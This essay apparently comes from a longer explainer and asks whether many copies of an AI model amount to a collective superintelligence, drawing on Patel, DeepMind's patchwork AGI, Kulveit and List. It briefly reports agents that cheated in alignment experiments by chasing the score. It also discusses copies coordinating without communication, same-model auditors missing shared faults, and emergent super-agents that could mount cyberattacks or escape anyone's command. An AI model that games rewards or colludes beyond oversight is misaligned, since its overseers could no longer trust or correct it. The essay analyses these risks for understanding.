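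The historical evidence on whether more minds produce more great discoveries is disputed. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported counting scientific advances using four lists of the most significant ones. Between 1800 and 2000, the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while the number of scientists probably rose about as much, so the total number of advances barely changed. He attributed this to limited attention, because scientists can read only so many papers and most read the same few. In his view, adding researchers mostly adds work that nobody notices.

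Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, were fairly simple, but a few years later a publishable result might require stacking layers of graphene and another material with extreme precision. The lists are also poor evidence, because people who list the greatest achievements of each generation tend to pick about the same number for each, however many there were. If attention is the limit, better ways of filtering and passing on results would help a country of copies more than extra copies would, but if the easy discoveries are gone, science needs either many more researchers or better ones.

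Experiments with small groups also give conflicting results on how much individual members' ability matters. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and colleagues, who gave groups tasks such as visual puzzles, negotiation and checkers. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and their success depended more on how well the group coordinated than on how intelligent the members were. But in 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' IQ accounted for most of the difference in performance between groups. All of these groups had only a handful of members, so the results are weak evidence about a population of millions.

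### Copying and merging what workers know

In January 2025 Patel published *What fully automated firms will look like*, the most detailed account of how a population of copies might outperform a human organization. The piece, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a company staffed and managed entirely by AI. Patel argues that people who focus on how smart each model will be overlook the advantages that AI workers have simply because they are digital. He gave this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

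Patel begins with the ability to copy AI workers. Google could have a million engineers as good as its best one, and could copy whole teams that had worked well together. Copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and conduct every negotiation. The company could also use far more computing power for some jobs than for others. Patel thinks $100 billion a year might be a sensible budget for a central "mega-Sundar" that compares thousands of possible strategies.

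Merging is more radical. Human workers take years to learn a job, and much of what they know disappears when they leave. Patel expects the central model to absorb whatever its specialized copies learn, through summaries, exchanges of internal numerical states, or changes to its weights. The company would then look like a single intelligence from the outside. He also points out that successful human firms can't reproduce, because their culture depends on particular people. A company made of software could clone itself, and its most successful clones could become the starting point for the next generation.

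Models can already be copied, but merging what the copies learn mostly isn't possible yet. Carlini's agents learned from one another only through shared files, and a year after the essay Patel complained that he couldn't coach a model to get better at a job. Complete merging would also take a lot of computing. A million copies that each write 30 tokens a second produce about 2.6 trillion tokens a day. Training needs about three times as much computation per token, but it uses the chips three or four times as efficiently. Learning from everything the copies write would therefore take about as much chip time as writing it, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run only about half as many copies. Most of what they write isn't worth learning, so a company would select and summarize it, and would lose some of the detail that Patel expects merging to preserve. In a footnote, he considers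 whether that loss might be an advantage, because compressing an experience into a short message can bring out the useful insight.

Patel also expects an automated company to avoid the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own aims instead of the company's. Copies have no careers to protect, but they can still pursue the wrong aim, as the agents that cheated in the alignment experiments did when they pursued the score the researchers had set rather than what the researchers wanted. Patel thinks the problem would get worse between the company and its shareholders, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

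Copies could communicate so easily that firms would probably grow much larger, but he doesn't conclude that one company would take over the economy. A company that plans everything internally can drift away from what customers want, and it needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are any good. The market checks a company's plans in this way, and copies doing research face the same difficulty when they have no reliable checker.

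### General intelligence as a property of groups

Patel assumes workers that can each do almost anything a person can. Two other accounts attribute general intelligence to the group rather than to each worker. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI" that emerges from many agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. The paper defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Each agent has skills or tools that others lack, and passes on work it can't do. In the paper's example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyze trends, and an orchestrator combines the results into a financial report that none of them could have written alone.

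Proponents of "patchwork AGI" expect economics to favor a group of specialized agents over a single general model, because the strongest model costs too much for most tasks and cheap specialists are good enough. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly direct the agents and check their work. People might also work as specialists whom the agents hire for narrow or physical jobs. The system would still count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals.

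The example fits the evidence, since Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents gained most over a single agent on financial analysis. But a patchwork is necessary only if individual models remain limited, and they are becoming less so. Tomašev and colleagues put most models' time horizons on software tasks below three hours. Within a year of their paper, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks. A model that can search, read documents and run code in one session has less need for other agents. Tomašev and colleagues also expected that a coordinator could deal with every agent directly, without layers of management, but a thousand short reports already contain about as much text as a current model can read in one session.

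Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of weak, varied agents that is useful because its members differ, whereas Amodei's geniuses are strong and identical apart from some extra training. A patchwork of varied agents would tend to fail where one agent hands work to another, while a country of copies would tend to make the same mistake everywhere at once.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), arguing that intelligence has always been social. They call the prediction of a single mind improving itself to godlike ability "almost certainly wrong." They see earlier leaps in intelligence as the emergence of new kinds of groups. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than a human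 lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what his records did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

Their main experimental evidence comes from single models. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce what they call a "society of thought", in which a model questions and corrects itself from different viewpoints within one chain of reasoning. Strengthening this conversational style made the models more accurate on hard problems, and models rewarded only for correct answers became more conversational. Evans and colleagues expect agents to split into copies, argue and recombine as a problem requires, and they expect superhuman intelligence to grow "like a city" of people and AI agents.

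The experiment can also support the opposite conclusion. If a single model can stage a debate within one session, it can get some of the benefits of a group without passing messages between agents. The reading group's guide had made a similar point about Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, that a sufficiently fast mind could take different approaches one after another and so be at least as capable as a comparable collective. The historical argument also has a gap, because people could add to their intelligence mainly by organizing only because they couldn't enlarge their brains, while developers can make larger and better models. The 2026 advances in mathematics came mostly from better models, often working from a single prompt, rather than from larger groups.

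Evans and colleagues could reply that those models learned from the writings of millions of people and worked on problems posed by a community of mathematicians. That is true, but if learning from human texts makes a model social, then any AI success would confirm their view. Their more useful claim is that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, such as defined roles, rules and audits, as into the agents themselves. The experience of Cursor and Anthropic with badly organized agent teams supports this.

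### Is it a country?

The people of a country differ from one another, have their own interests, and go on existing when the government has no work for them. Copies of one model share weights and training, and they may have no interests beyond the tasks they are given. An operator can start 50 million of them in the morning and stop them at night. A vote among the copies would mostly reflect one model's opinion, instead of the 50 million opinions that a vote among as many people reflects.

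AI systems that share the same flaws are less likely to restrain one another. Evans and colleagues want AI systems in different branches of government to check each other and the private sector, as the American founders intended people to do. Amodei doubts that a balance of power among AI systems would be reliable. He writes that people vary enormously, whereas AI companies use similar training methods that could fail in similar ways. Training is also so expensive that all systems may derive from a very small number of base models. An auditor built on the same model as the system it audits would probably miss the faults that the system itself misses.

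The analogy also assumes that we know what counts as one inhabitant. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, questions this in *The Pando Problem* (2025). Pando is a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah, all genetically identical and growing from one root system. Cutting down one trunk doesn't harm the others, so each trunk is in some ways an individual, but so is the whole grove. Similarly, "the AI" could mean one session, the weights that all sessions share, or the character the company has trained the model to have.

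Kulveit thinks that treating copies like people leads to two opposite mistakes. It can make them seem more consistent and purposeful than they are, since their behavior changes a lot with context. It can also hide cooperation that needs no communication, because copies with the same training can predict what the others will do and act accordingly. He compares this to European colonists, who transformed continents through shared assumptions and incentives without a common plan. He suggests testing any conclusion about AI safety by asking whether it still holds if the boundaries between AI individuals are different. The national security adviser's worry about a hostile country holds up under this test only if the copies act as one.

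*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* separates three things that two sessions may share: weights, activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it works through a session) and reward in training. Two sessions can share some of these without the others. For example, developers could have two copies of a model solve different halves of a math problem and reward both for the combined answer. The copies would then have the same weights and reward but different activations. Developers could also train two companies' models to take turns in one conversation and reward them as a single player. If developers train agents for teamwork, as Epoch AI expects, the choice of reward will partly determine whether a population behaves like many agents or like one.

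#### Group agency

Philosophers have asked similar questions about companies and states. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some organizations are agents in their own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarizes List's later view that an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He thinks suitably organized firms, courts and states literally meet this description, because social scientists couldn't make sense of their behavior without treating them as agents.

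One of their reasons is that a group's views can't always be the views of most of its members. Suppose three copies have read different reports on a new drug and must decide whether to approve it, which they should do only if it is both safe and effective.

| | Is it safe? | Is it effective? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy B | yes | no | no |
| Copy C | no | yes | no |
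| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the group follows the majority on every question, it holds that the drug is safe and effective but should not be approved. To be consistent, it needs a rule, such as letting the votes on safety and effectiveness decide approval. Under that rule, it approves a drug that two of its three members would reject. The decision comes from the group's procedure, not from a count of its members' opinions on approval. Copies could disagree like this if they had read different evidence, but would rarely do so if they had read the same evidence.

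Critics reply that a group has only "aggregated" agency, the sum of what its members do, and never "conglomerated" agency that belongs to the group itself. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but it matters less for predicting what a population of copies will do. If a group reliably pursues a goal, outsiders have to plan for that whether or not the goal belongs to the group itself.

By List's conditions, the copies of Claude that serve separate customers are not a group agent. They have no common picture of the world beyond what they learned in training, no joint goal and no way to decide anything together. Cursor's hierarchy of agents came closer, because its planners and judge gave it a way to make joint decisions. But people chose its goal and could stop it at any time. So the population in a datacenter could be many agents, one agent or something in between, depending on how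 its operators train and organize it.

Operators might also create a group agent by accident. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that simple AI systems could together form a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of them has. For example, several agents might combine harmless individual skills into a cyberattack. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how competition could have the same effect. If specialized agents are more efficient, competition will favor them, and they will have to coordinate. Group agency can easily emerge from that coordination. There might be nobody who could give orders to a country formed this way.

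### Superintelligence without an arrival date

Good's machine either surpasses the cleverest person or doesn't, so there would be a definite date when it first existed. Whether a model is superintelligent as a collective, however, depends on how many copies are running, how fast they run, how they are organized and what they are working on. A regulation that covers any model above some amount of training computation treats a model with a thousand copies and one with ten million alike, although the two populations could have very different effects.

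Exam scores describe one copy, so a population of copies needs other measures. Researchers could ask how large a human organization would need to be to match the population's output in the same time, and whether the copies achieve more together than separately. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fair test of the second question gives the group and a set of independent agents the same amount of computation. The comparison matters most when each member knows something the others don't, because the group can then succeed only by sharing facts, which groups of language models often fail to do.

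Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival and that people might not recognize it at first. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. They also suggest watching for "intelligence cores", stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. Watching for these signs would require companies to share records of how their agents communicate, which they have little reason to do now.

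Gradual arrival is not guaranteed, however. If some problems need a better mind rather than more minds, a better model may suddenly solve them. Better organization can also produce a jump in ability, and Tomašev and colleagues mention a new orchestrator that divides work more cleverly among existing agents. The number of agents would stay the same, and tests of individual agents would show no change.

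Amodei told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it". That is plausible if each copy is a genius, because testing one copy would reveal it. But if only the group as a whole has that ability, officials could test every copy individually and still miss it.
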